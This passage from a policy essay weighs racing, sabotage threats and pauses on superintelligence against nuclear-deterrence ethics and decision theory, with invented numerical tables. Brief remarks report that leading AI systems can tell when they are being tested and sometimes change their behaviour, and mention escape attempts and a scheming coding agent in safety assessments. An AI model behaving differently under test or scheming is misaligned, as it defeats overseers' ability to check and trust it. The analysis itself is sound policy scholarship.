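The disagreement has some identifiable causes. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that experts differed partly in how familiar they were with the main arguments about AI safety. They also fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Lohn adds that the concerned forecasters were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics expected sweeping changes to happen slowly. More surveys would measure these differences more precisely but wouldn't show which side is right.

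### Whether such numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. There are no similar past cases from which to estimate that chance, as an insurer would. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparisons people have proposed (the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths) do not help with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people will lose control of it. They write that readers would ask for evidence if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, and that a figure for AI extinction deserves the same treatment.

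In later work with Rishi Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. A government can strengthen its hospitals and computer networks without agreeing on the probability of extinction, but it would probably need some view of the odds to choose between racing and pausing.

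*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that rough and disputed probabilities are common in risk management, and that people have to work with them whenever doing nothing is one of the options. Its example is *Challenger*, where engineers warned against the launch without large statistical trials to support them. But the shuttle had flown two dozen times, and the engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights. That evidence is more like the record of nuclear false alarms than anything available for superintelligence.

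The forum essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that anyone who confidently dismisses AI risk must think either that the probability is negligible or that a larger one is not worth acting on, and that both positions need defending. In the earlier invented example, where the break-even ratio was 20 and the lesser disaster had a 30 percent chance, running the greater risk made sense only if its probability was below 1.5 percent. A government that raced in that situation while declining to estimate the risk would be acting as though it were below that figure.

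The implied figure is only as accurate as the other numbers used to infer it, though. The same decision could come from a government that thinks loss of control has a 10 percent chance and that domination is nearly as bad as extinction. If a government follows maximin, its decision doesn't imply any probability. An estimate inferred from a decision also gives no reason to think the decision was right. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept that governments have to choose and still object to presenting a guess as a measurement.

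Williams and colleagues defend numbers on the more modest grounds that they let people see when they disagree. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, American military chiefs put its chance of success at 30 percent but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. Clarity is a good reason for Hubinger to say "over 10 percent" instead of "a serious risk", but it doesn't justify a government putting 10 percent into a formula.

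Lohn would still put numbers on the odds, but would ask for more than one. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls *belief*, and at most 4/6, which he calls *plausibility*. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between belief and plausibility comes from ignorance, and he thinks ignorance, rather than randomness, is the main form of uncertainty about AI.

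Each expert would divide 100 percent between confidence that catastrophe will happen, confidence that it won't, and ignorance. An estimate of 25 percent could come from an expert who thinks they know the odds and answers 25, 75 and 0. It could also come from one who knows almost nothing but finds the little evidence for safety three times as strong as the evidence for doom, and answers 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6. The second expert's plausibility for catastrophe, which is confidence that it will happen plus ignorance, is 99.7 percent. Policymakers would learn something important by asking which answer an expert meant. Lohn concedes that both approaches try to "quantify the unknowable", and that different rules for combining experts' answers can produce strange results. A government also couldn't use a range from 0.1 to 99.7 percent to judge whether the risk is above or below 1.5 percent.

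### Ways to survive or fail that nobody has listed

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a more systematic attempt, by three other philosophers, to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe. They describe four layers of protection. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, the systems might have harmless goals, or people might detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity dies out only if all four layers fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent.

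Grossi shows how easily this figure can change without anyone learning anything new about AI. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, and that oversight is no help if alignment has already failed. Allowing for this raises the failure rate of the last layer to 75 percent and the total to about 9.4 percent. Some oversight also depends on a successful ban, and allowing for that as well raises the total to 10.4 percent.

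The list itself may be incomplete, a problem Grossi calls *state-space uncertainty*. A fifth layer could stand for every other way humanity might survive. If that layer has a 50 percent chance of success, it halves the original result to about 3.1 percent. But if it actually contains four separate ways of surviving, each with a 50 percent chance, the result is 0.39 percent. Grossi concludes that we probably cannot give the overall chance even as a range. The example can only lower the figure because it only adds ways to survive, but an unknown cause that made several layers fail together would raise it.

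*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that someone who lists too few ways the world might be may rule out a policy because it seems worse than another in every case listed, even though it would be better in a case they left out. If the list is too long and fanciful, almost no policy can be ruled out.

With *option uncertainty*, people know what they are choosing but not what it will lead to. Grossi imagines a frightening accident that leads to a ban. AI research loses its funding, but someone eventually builds a powerful system anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself. Humans then understand the system less well than if research had continued, so the failed ban has made oversight harder. Something similar may have happened with nuclear power, where accidents cut off funding that might have produced safer reactors. Plan A favors slowing down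 over stopping because of a similar worry.

### Which inputs are better

| What an estimate needs | Nuclear war | Loss of control of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Record of exposure | 77 years since 1949 | None |
| Smaller failures to learn from | False alarms and crises | Tests of weaker systems, and accidents with them |
| List of ways it could happen | Fourteen scenarios in a model by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, which may cover nearly all of them | Disputed |
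| How bad it would be | Blast effects well measured, effects on climate and society poorly understood | Disputed, from loss of power to extinction |

The biggest advantage in estimating the odds of nuclear war is the record of exposure, which also helps with Grossi's problem. Any cause present throughout the 77-year record had that long to produce a war, so the limit of 3.8 percent a year covers even causes that no analyst has thought of. There is no comparable limit for superintelligence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes attempts to borrow fault trees from the nuclear industry and reports that researchers dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers used in them.

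AI risk is easier to estimate in one respect, because a company can run an AI system through a million tasks before releasing it, whereas nobody can stage repeated superpower crises to see how many end in war. The tests can even provide evidence about kinds of failure that have not appeared yet. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial brings a new kind of failure is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If 12 kinds of failure appeared exactly once each in 10,000 sessions, the estimated chance is about 0.12 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however long testing continues.

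If a million tests produce no attempt to escape human control, the same 5 percent convention still allows a rate of up to about three attempts per million sessions, or 3,000 in a billion. This bound assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Rendall and colleagues note that leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, a problem that doesn't arise with false alarms at radar stations.

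The more serious difficulty is that a government deciding whether to race needs to know about a model that may be several generations away, even if testing can show a company whether this year's model is safe to release. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applied one method of safety assessment to a scheming AI coding agent and to the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, and found that the ways the coding agent could cause harm were easier to list and plausibly easier to prevent. Rendall and colleagues also worry that apparent success with AGI could make governments and companies complacent, as decades without nuclear war have done.

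People also have reasons to influence the estimates. Ruhl observes that governments design nuclear policies partly to shape how dangerous their rivals think a war would be. Axios reports that many people dismissed Hubinger's warning as marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. The suspicion may be unfair, but the public can't check the figure, so people have to decide whether to trust the person who gave it.

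Policy changes the probabilities that people are trying to estimate for both AI catastrophe and nuclear war. Williams and colleagues handled this well by asking how particular events and policies would change each forecast. The median expert thought that a war between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of nuclear catastrophe, that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it, and that six proposed safety measures together would halve it.

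Most published AI estimates give one overall figure, which is much less useful for a decision than separate figures for racing and pausing. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. One thinks it is 20 percent if countries race and zero if they pause, and that each course is equally likely. The other thinks it is 10 percent whatever they do. Only the first researcher would expect a pause to reduce the risk. Hubinger's "over 10 percent" is compatible with either view. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, came closer to giving separate estimates when he said that he expects humanity to lose control permanently *if* it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. He did not say how likely he thought humanity was to do so under a race or under a pause.

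## Choosing between racing, sabotage threats and a pause when the odds are unknown

Even without separate odds for racing and pausing, a government can list what each policy might lead to. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for using such a list to choose a policy, some of which need no probabilities while others need a ranking or range of them.

### Four policies in one table

The government doesn't know whether its rival will try to build superintelligence, or whether anyone could control a superintelligence built with the methods of the time. The columns below combine these two unknowns.

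| Policy | Rival tries, control would hold | Rival tries, control would fail | Rival doesn't try, control would hold | Rival doesn't try, control would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Own side wins, or the rival dominates | Extinction | Own side has a controlled superintelligence | Extinction |
| MAIM | Sabotage works, or the rival dominates; possible war | Sabotage works, or extinction; possible war | No superintelligence; possible war by mistake | No superintelligence; possible war by mistake |
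| Unilateral pause | The rival dominates | Extinction | No superintelligence | No superintelligence |
| Agreed pause | Inspectors stop the cheating, or the rival dominates | Inspectors stop the cheating, or extinction | No superintelligence | No superintelligence |

The table counts loss of control as extinction and assumes that either both countries would keep control or both would lose it. The last row applies only if the rival has signed, so a government can't choose it alone. An agreement enforced by military strikes, like the one MIRI drafted, would also carry a risk of war.

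### Maximin

Every policy can end in extinction if the rival tries to build superintelligence and control would fail. Maximin, which compares policies only by their worst results, therefore ranks all four equally. The agreed pause ranks first only if cheating is impossible, because its worst result is then a world without superintelligence.

Maximin can look decisive when a table leaves out a possible result. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists what could go wrong when governments decide whether to sign a treaty halting progress towards superintelligence. Wrongly refusing leads to human extinction, while a nation that wrongly halts loses the benefits of frontier AI and may fall behind countries that don't sign or comply. Someone who applied maximin to this list would sign. But one of those other countries could also cause extinction,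 and adding that possibility makes the worst result of signing as bad as the worst result of refusing.

A variant called lexicographic maximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst results, then the third-worst. The economist Eric Maskin (1979) derived both versions from more basic conditions on how people choose. In the table, racing leads to extinction in two columns and a unilateral pause in only one, so the pause ranks higher under this variant. Dividing the columns more finely wouldn't change this, because racing leads to extinction wherever the pause does. The ranking could change if one country were more careful than the other, because racing might then prevent an extinction that the rival would have caused.

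Supporters of maximin recommend it only under certain conditions, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein reviews in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. The philosopher John Rawls gave three: the chooser can't assign probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would find the worst results of the other options unacceptable. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds has good reason to choose B.

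AI arguably meets the condition about probabilities but doesn't fit the other two well. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. And no policy in the table guarantees an acceptable minimum, whereas option B does.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster applied maximin to energy policy in *Risk, uncertainty and nuclear power* (1979). Maximin favoured fossil fuels because their worst consequence was less bad than that of nuclear power. In a later book that Sunstein cites, Elster recommends the rule when the options have the same best consequences. Two ways of generating electricity roughly meet that condition, but racing and pausing meet it only if the pause eventually ends and humanity gets the same benefits.

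Elster's article also discusses goods that consist in being ahead of other people. If everyone wants to be ahead, he argues, everyone has to run as fast as possible to stay in the same place. Part of the benefit of winning an AI race is a good of this kind, which matters to each government but adds nothing for the world as a whole. The best outcomes of racing and of a temporary pause are therefore closer in value for the world than for a single government.

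Economists have objected that someone who follows maximin must be infinitely averse to risk, because no gain, however likely, could make up for a slightly worse worst case. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes probabilities that nobody has under true uncertainty. He accepts that the objection has force when people know that the probability of disaster is small. He also points out that a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend so much to eliminate even one that it had nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90 percent chance of happening.

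*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two defenses of focusing on the worst case. One is pessimism about probabilities that nobody can estimate precisely. The other is giving bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. Better estimates would remove the reason for only the first.

### Dominance and regret

Nearly all decision theorists agree that people should discard a dominated option, according to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. But no policy in the table is best in every column. Racing gives the best result if control would hold and the rival doesn't try, but leads to extinction if control would fail. MAIM does better than a unilateral pause when sabotage works and worse when a mistaken attack starts a war.

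The agreed pause dominates the unilateral pause if we ignore the costs and dangers of enforcement. Both give the same result when the rival holds back, and under an agreed pause inspectors sometimes stop a rival that cheats. This is a good reason to seek an agreement, but it doesn't help a government whose rival has refused one.

Lackey's dominance argument fails if disarmament makes an attack more likely. The same problem arises here, because a rival's decision to build may well depend on the policy a government chooses. A dominance argument requires that the choice not affect which outcome the rival brings about, a condition that *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) calls act-state independence. One solution is to classify rivals by how they would respond to each policy, since the choice of policy doesn't change what kind of rival a government faces.

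| Kind of rival | Control would hold: racing | Control would hold: pausing | Control would fail: racing | Control would fail: pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds in any case | Contest | Domination | Extinction | Extinction |
| Never builds | Victory | No superintelligence | Extinction | No superintelligence |
| Builds only if the other side races | Contest | No superintelligence | Extinction | No superintelligence |
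| Builds only if the other side pauses | Victory | Domination | Extinction | Extinction |

If control would fail, pausing is never worse than racing and is better against two kinds of rival, so a government that was sure control would fail could choose to pause without knowing anything about its rival. If control would hold, racing is better against every kind of rival except perhaps one that builds only in response. Against that rival, the government has to decide whether a chance of victory is worth a chance of domination.

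*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a case where one side's waiting doesn't change the chance of global catastrophe, as when a rival will build regardless. The size of the catastrophe then doesn't affect when a player should deploy its system. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. A dominance argument may also fail because the payoff table omits a possibility, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) warns that people can't conceive of every relevant event involving frontier AI.

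*Minimax regret* is another rule that needs no probabilities, though it does need numerical values for the outcomes. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines an action's regret as the difference between its outcome and the best outcome any available action would have achieved in the same circumstances. The rule selects the action whose largest regret is smallest. Maximin instead ranks actions by their worst outcomes, regardless of whether another action would have done better in those circumstances.

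Suppose that extinction scores −1, domination by a rival −0.1, no superintelligence 0, and controlling one's own superintelligence +0.05. If racing gives an 80 percent chance of victory and a 20 percent chance of domination, its average score is (0.8 × 0.05) − (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.02.

| Case | Racing | Unilateral pause | Regret from racing | Regret from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival tries, control would hold | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.12 |
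| Rival tries, control would fail | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival doesn't try, control would hold | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Rival doesn't try, control would fail | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The largest regret is 1 for racing and 0.12 for pausing, so pausing is the minimax-regret choice. It would remain so if domination were as bad as extinction, though its largest regret would rise to 0.84. Minimax regret works where maximin fails because extinction that neither policy could have prevented adds no regret.

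But adding MAIM to the options removes the unilateral pause's advantage over racing. In some cases sabotage would have stopped an uncontrollable project that a unilateral pause did not, so the largest regret from pausing rises to 1, the same as for racing. Once the agreed pause is also available, all four policies tie at 1, provided that each ends in extinction in some case where another would have prevented it. Critics of minimax regret object that adding a new option can change how two existing ones compare. A defender can reply that a government has more to regret if it could have stopped a disaster than if it had no means of doing so.

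### Kavka's conditions applied to AI

Kavka's principle of minimising the chance of any disaster is meant for decision-makers who lack reliable figures, as governments deciding about superintelligence do. Those governments would also have to agree on which disaster is worse. Most people would consider extinction worse than domination by a rival state, but someone who expects domination to mean permanent totalitarian rule might not.

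People agree much less about which disaster is more likely. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe vary enormously, and estimates of how China would respond to an American pause are based on little evidence. Kavka also thought his argument failed if the greater disaster was likely. Sceptics about AI risk would say that it is unlikely enough for the argument to apply to AI, but people who expect loss of control would disagree.

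The last difficulty is that the principle takes no account of how much worse extinction may be than domination. Using the figures from the earlier comparison of racing and pausing, a country that races has a 10 percent chance of losing control and otherwise a 20 percent chance of being dominated. Its total chance of disaster is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28

A unilateral pause ends in disaster whenever the rival builds, so the principle favours pausing only if the chance that the rival builds is below 28 percent. With the same figures, minimising expected loss favours pausing up to a 62 percent chance if domination is a tenth as bad as extinction, and up to 93 percent if it is a hundredth as bad. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than domination therefore has little reason to accept the 28 percent limit.

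MAIM makes it harder to work from rankings because it adds the chance of war. As McMahan showed for the nuclear case, we can't always tell which policy has the larger total risk by ranking the separate chances. Kavka's defenders can fairly answer that he designed the principle for cases where people agree on the rankings and the disasters are similar in size. That answer saves the principle, but the AI choice isn't one of those cases.

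### Ranges of probability

People who can't name a single probability may still be able to rule some out. Decision theorists call the remaining probabilities a *credal set*. A rule called E-admissibility keeps every policy that has the lowest expected loss under at least one probability in the set. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) traces both ideas to the philosopher Isaac Levi's work in 1978.

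To apply this to the four policies, let k be the chance that control would fail. Extinction again has a loss of 1 and domination a loss of 0.1, and a country that races and keeps control again has a 20 percent chance of being dominated. Leaving out the benefits of AI, the expected loss from racing is

k + (1 − k) × 0.2 × 0.1

For the three policies that hold back, it is

(chance that the rival builds anyway) × [k + (1 − k) × 0.1]

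MAIM has an extra loss of 0.01 for the danger of war. The ranges below are invented, and each quantity can vary independently within its range.

| Quantity | Narrow range | Medium range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control would fail (k) | 9–11% | 5–20% | 1–50% |
| Rival builds despite a unilateral pause | 50–60% | 30–80% | 10–95% |
| Rival builds despite MAIM | 30–40% | 20–60% | 5–90% |
| Rival builds despite an agreement | 15–25% | 10–40% | 5–80% |

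The expected losses are then:

| Policy | Narrow range | Medium range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.108–0.128 | 0.069–0.216 | 0.030–0.510 |
| Unilateral pause | 0.091–0.119 | 0.044–0.224 | 0.011–0.523 |
| MAIM | 0.064–0.090 | 0.039–0.178 | 0.015–0.505 |
| Agreed pause | 0.027–0.050 | 0.015–0.112 | 0.005–0.440 |
| **Policies that could be best** | Agreed pause | All except racing | All four |

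With the medium ranges, racing is ruled out. Its expected loss is as low as 0.069 only if k is 5 percent, and at that value the expected loss from an agreed pause is at most 0.058. The loss from a pause can reach 0.112, but only at other values of k, so comparing the two ranges without matching k would wrongly leave racing as an option.

A policy is ruled out only if another policy beats it for every combination of values. Widening a range adds combinations, so it can bring policies back but never rule one out, and wide ranges often don't identify a single best policy. With the wide ranges, a government could justify racing by assuming that control is almost certain to hold and agreements nearly always fail, or justify a unilateral pause by assuming that the rival would probably copy it.

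A more decisive rule, Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), selects the policy whose worst expected loss is smallest. With the wide ranges, it selects the agreed pause, whose worst expected loss is 0.440. But if the rival's chance of building despite an agreement could be as high as 95 percent instead of 80, that loss rises to 0.523 and the rule selects MAIM, at 0.505. The recommendation therefore depends on the ends of the ranges, which are often the figures people are least sure about.

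A range of 1 to 50 percent may tell a government little, but it is easier to believe than a claim that the chance is exactly 10 percent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* quotes what the economist Charles Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, under which stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. This is the usual reply to the objection that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single number.

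A range of estimates can also settle a choice if every value in it favors the same option. Sunstein gives the example of a technology that costs $500 million and has benefits between $600 million and $500 billion. Banning it would be a mistake whatever the true figure is. In the AI model, an agreed pause beats racing for every k of 1 percent or more if the rival's chance of building despite the agreement is known to be below 27 percent. A government that accepts the model's other figures would learn more by studying how well inspections work than by asking for another estimate of extinction risk.

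However, that chance will change over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower six months behind a leader that has stopped. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but only 5.74 months after two years, because computing power keeps growing. This leaves less time to respond to cheating, so deterring it requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, each country gains more from cooperating than monitoring costs, but only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, still well short of the five-year stop in Plan A.

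### Making catastrophe impossible

Goodin's case for disarmament starts from ignorance of the odds. In *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty* (1995, first published as an article in 1985), he objects that deterrence amounts to "playing the odds without knowing the odds". He rejects rankings of likelihood as well as single probabilities. In his view, people didn't even know whether cruise missiles or space-based defences made nuclear war more or less likely.

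He proposed sorting outcomes into the impossible, the possible and the certain, and he counted an outcome as impossible if no credible scenario leads to it. He argued that when people know a policy would make a disaster impossible, but can't estimate how likely the disaster is under the alternatives, they should choose that policy.

Goodin thought unilateral nuclear disarmament met this standard if the disarming superpower kept purely defensive conventional forces. He argued that a minimally rational rival would have no reason to launch an all-out attack, because a conqueror doesn't want to destroy what it hopes to gain. His argument depends on only two countries having enormous arsenals and on the remaining nuclear power not being bent on genocide.

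Goodin knew that deterrence was also meant to prevent tyranny. But he argued that disarmament is the better choice even if preventing all-out nuclear war is only as important as all the competing goals together. Disarmament fully prevents such a war and may partly achieve the other goals, since conventional forces could still resist an invader. Keeping the weapons at best achieves all the other goals, while leaving nuclear war possible.

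Lackey objected that the same reasoning would require people to remove every potentially lethal object from their homes to make murder impossible. Goodin replied that people can reasonably use probabilities for carving knives, because long experience gives reliable estimates of how often they are used to kill. His reply would also allow people to judge familiar AI systems by their record while treating superintelligence differently.

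None of the four AI policies makes extinction impossible. Racing creates a new way for it to happen, a unilateral pause leaves the rival free to build, and sabotage can fail. An agreed pause might meet Goodin's standard if inspectors could find every project, but MIRI concedes that some research might escape notice under its draft treaty. Goodin needed the number of superpowers with large nuclear arsenals to fall to one, whereas the number of countries and groups building superintelligence would have to fall to zero.

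Goodin also thought that people should close off as many paths to bad outcomes as they can. This weaker advice favours a unilateral pause over racing, because a pause removes the danger from one's own system. Counting paths is generally a poor guide, since one path can be more likely than ten others combined, but a defender of pausing doesn't need to count here, because racing leaves the rival's path open and adds another. The argument fails if pausing leads the rival to build a system it otherwise wouldn't have built, and Goodin's method provides no way to estimate how likely that is.

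### Infinite losses

Goodin had a second reason for setting probabilities aside. If a disaster is infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. But if disarming and staying armed both carry some chance of nuclear catastrophe, both have an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses can't show which is better.

Nelson (2009), in *Nuclear Disarmament*, gets around this by comparing the expected time until the first catastrophe. Let a be the annual risk in a nuclear-armed world, d the annual risk after disarmament, and t the chance of a catastrophe during disarmament itself. Disarmament is better if

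1/a < (1 − t)/d

For example, if a is 1 percent, the expected wait in an armed world is 100 years. If d is 0.2 percent and t is 10 percent, the expected wait after choosing to disarm is 450 years. With the same a and d, disarming remains the better choice until t reaches 80 percent.

Nelson wrote only about nuclear weapons, but the comparison also works for AI. Racing resembles disarmament because it concentrates much of the danger in a short transition. A unilateral pause resembles the armed world because the danger that someone else builds an uncontrolled system continues every year. Suppose that racing has a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction, and that a controlled superintelligence would then keep the annual risk at 0.01 percent. The expected time to extinction is 9,000 years, compared with 200 years for a permanent pause with an annual risk of 0.5 percent. By this measure, racing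 would be better unless it had more than a 98 percent chance of killing everyone.

A small chance of a very long future can raise the average wait enormously, even if nearly everyone who takes the gamble dies at once. Most people would regard that as a reason to reject the average wait as a measure. But *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that any theory of risky choice that never accepts terrible odds for an enormous prize must sometimes either refuse an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or allow one option to beat a second, and the second to beat a third, without the first beating the third.

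A defender of Nelson's measure can point out that it can favour a temporary pause over racing immediately if the pause makes the transition safer. Suppose that ten years of research would reduce the chance of losing control from 10 percent to 2 percent, with the annual risk still 0.5 percent during the pause. The expected wait would then be about 9,300 years, slightly longer than for racing now. Nelson noted that if the risks never changed, disarmament would be desirable either immediately or never. The temporary pause gives a longer expected wait here only because the risk of the transition falls during the pause.

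Nelson also considers minimising the highest risk that people face at any one time. This standard rules out disarmament if the transition carries any risk, and it would rule out racing for the same reason. Nelson concludes that support for keeping nuclear weapons is associated with a bias towards the present generation, and support for disarmament with giving all future generations equal weight. With AI, concern for future generations could favour racing over a permanent pause if controlled superintelligence would make the world much safer for a very long time.

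## Conditions for accepting an extinction risk that nobody can measure

Some defenders of nuclear deterrence accepted it temporarily, on conditions such as governments shrinking their arsenals, without claiming to know that it was safer than disarmament. This avoids part of the problem of unknown odds, because people can check whether arsenals are shrinking without knowing the chance of war.

### The bishops, Quinlan and Sagan

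In May 1983 the Roman Catholic bishops of the United States published a pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*. They offered a "strictly conditional acceptance" of deterrence as "a step on the way toward a progressive disarmament" (quoted in Sagan, 2023, *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*). A government could keep its nuclear weapons for now if it was working to get rid of them. On the usual reading, the bishops also condemned virtually every use of those weapons.

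Michael Quinlan, a British civil servant who had worked mainly in the Ministry of Defence, also accepted deterrence but thought the bishops' version was incoherent. *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (Quinlan, 1987) argued that weapons deter only because someone might use them. A government that followed the bishops would train thousands of people to launch missiles while announcing that it would never launch them and hoping that its enemies didn't believe the announcement. The bluff might work for a few years, but over decades an adversary could come to believe the announcement. The people rehearsing the attacks might also decide that they were living a lie and leave. And if deterrence failed, the country would have to accept defeat, however cruel the aggressor.

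The bishops could have replied that an awkward position is tolerable for a short time. Quinlan did not expect the time to be short, because nobody can unlearn how to build a bomb and he thought radical political change in East or West was unlikely soon. He was wrong about the politics, since the Soviet Union dissolved four years after his article appeared. But the weapons outlasted the rivalry, which supports his advice not to excuse a flawed justification on the grounds that it will soon be unnecessary.

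Quinlan himself thought that using nuclear weapons could be right in extreme cases, if it did less harm than letting a tyrant win. He argued that stopping a tyranny could justify a hundred unintended civilian deaths but not a hundred million, so the limit must lie somewhere in between, and a country could build its forces to stay below it. That argument doesn't apply to superintelligence, because a government can't limit how much control it loses.

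Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, opposes unilateral disarmament by the United States but proposes five principles that would make its deterrence more just:

1. Aim at an adversary's military forces and leaders, not its population.
2. Never plan a nuclear attack on a target that conventional weapons could destroy.
3. Never attack civilians, even in reprisal for an attack on one's own.
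4. Threaten nuclear retaliation only against nuclear attacks, and defend against biological weapons and cyberattacks by making them ineffective.
5. Work in good faith towards worldwide nuclear disarmament.

Better technology makes the first two conditions easier to follow. Half of the 600-kiloton warheads on the American Polaris missiles of 1960 would have landed more than a mile from their targets. A modern American bomb usually lands within 100 feet of its target and can have as little as 2 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's explosive power. Such weapons would kill fewer civilians, but leaders might be more willing to use them. Sagan also concedes that threatening an enemy's leaders could make them fear a surprise attack, so a condition that makes deterrence more just can also make war more likely.

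Governments have only partly met these conditions. The United States declared in 2013 that it would not intentionally target civilian populations, but its 2022 nuclear posture review kept open the option of a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, contrary to the fourth principle. The world's arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, which looks like the progress the bishops wanted. But nine states now have nuclear weapons, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. GIS Reports' *Nuclear deterrence after arms control collapse* attributes the lack of further disarmament to rivalry among several powers.

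Pope Francis eventually declared that possessing nuclear weapons and threatening to use them were both immoral, as Weiner notes in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*. This in effect withdrew the Church's conditional acceptance of deterrence, but no nuclear state disarmed. The bishops could judge whether governments met their condition but had no power to enforce it.

### Imposing the risk on people who have not agreed to it

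A government that met all of Sagan's conditions would still expose other countries to the effects of a war they had not chosen to risk. Lackey took up this problem in his 1985 article *Immoral Risks*. His 1982 case for disarmament had relied on a casualty ratio of fifteen to one, but the 1985 argument against deterrence is *deontological*, meaning that it is based on people's duties to each other and not only on results.

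Lackey counted five countries that practised deterrence. They had 33 percent of the world's population, and the other two-thirds might also die in a nuclear winter. He cited the legal scholar George Fletcher, who held that imposing a risk is fair only if the people who face it can impose a similar one in return. Drivers endanger each other about equally, so a careful driver doesn't wrong the others. A country without nuclear weapons can't impose a similar risk on the nuclear powers, and they were trying to make sure that it never could.

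The two risks also differ in size. Lackey supposed that a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States, while American drivers killed about 20,000 people a year. At that rate, driving would take 10,000 years to cause as many deaths, and he did not believe deterrence could last that long without a catastrophe. The two risks would be equal if the annual chance of such a war were 0.01 percent. At 1 percent, the expected toll abroad would be 2 million deaths a year, a hundred times the toll from driving.

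The United States and China together have about 21 percent of the world's population. If either loses control of a superintelligence, the other 79 percent could die as well, so by Lackey's measure the objection is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. Fletcher's test oddly implies that the race would be fairer if every country had its own superintelligence project, even though everyone would be in more danger. It seems more important that people have some say in the risk, or gain enough from it that they could reasonably accept it. AI meets the second condition better than nuclear weapons do, because a patient in Kenya could benefit from a drug that an American system discovered.

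Weiner argues that a democracy should rely on deterrence only with its citizens' informed consent, partly because deterrence has depended on luck. She adds that even American presidents and members of Congress can't give fully informed consent, because they don't have full access to nuclear targeting plans. Deterrence also has some support outside the nuclear states. The Belfer Center describes a poll of 27,250 people in 24 countries which found that people support keeping nuclear arsenals for deterrence and also want to eliminate them, a view close to the bishops' position. But supporting deterrence in a poll doesn't amount to consenting to its risk, and people who object to deterrence are exposed to that risk too.

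Supporters of racing can reply that restraint also imposes risks on other people. If the United States pauses and China builds a superintelligence, people in Taiwan and Japan could come under Chinese domination without having agreed to the American pause. A pause would also make patients everywhere wait longer for cures. Quinlan similarly argued that renouncing nuclear weapons would leave them as an option only for the unscrupulous. If every policy endangers people who have not consented, we can't use a requirement of consent to choose between policies.

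Lackey's notes suggest an answer. He thought that anyone who reasons from duties must distinguish killing people from failing to save them. He also denied that the United States deserved credit for never having started a preventive war, just as a driver deserves no credit for staying sober. On this view, a country that pauses does not impose domination on anybody, and the blame would belong to the country that dominates. This is less convincing when the pausing country has promised to protect another, as the United States has promised to defend Japan.

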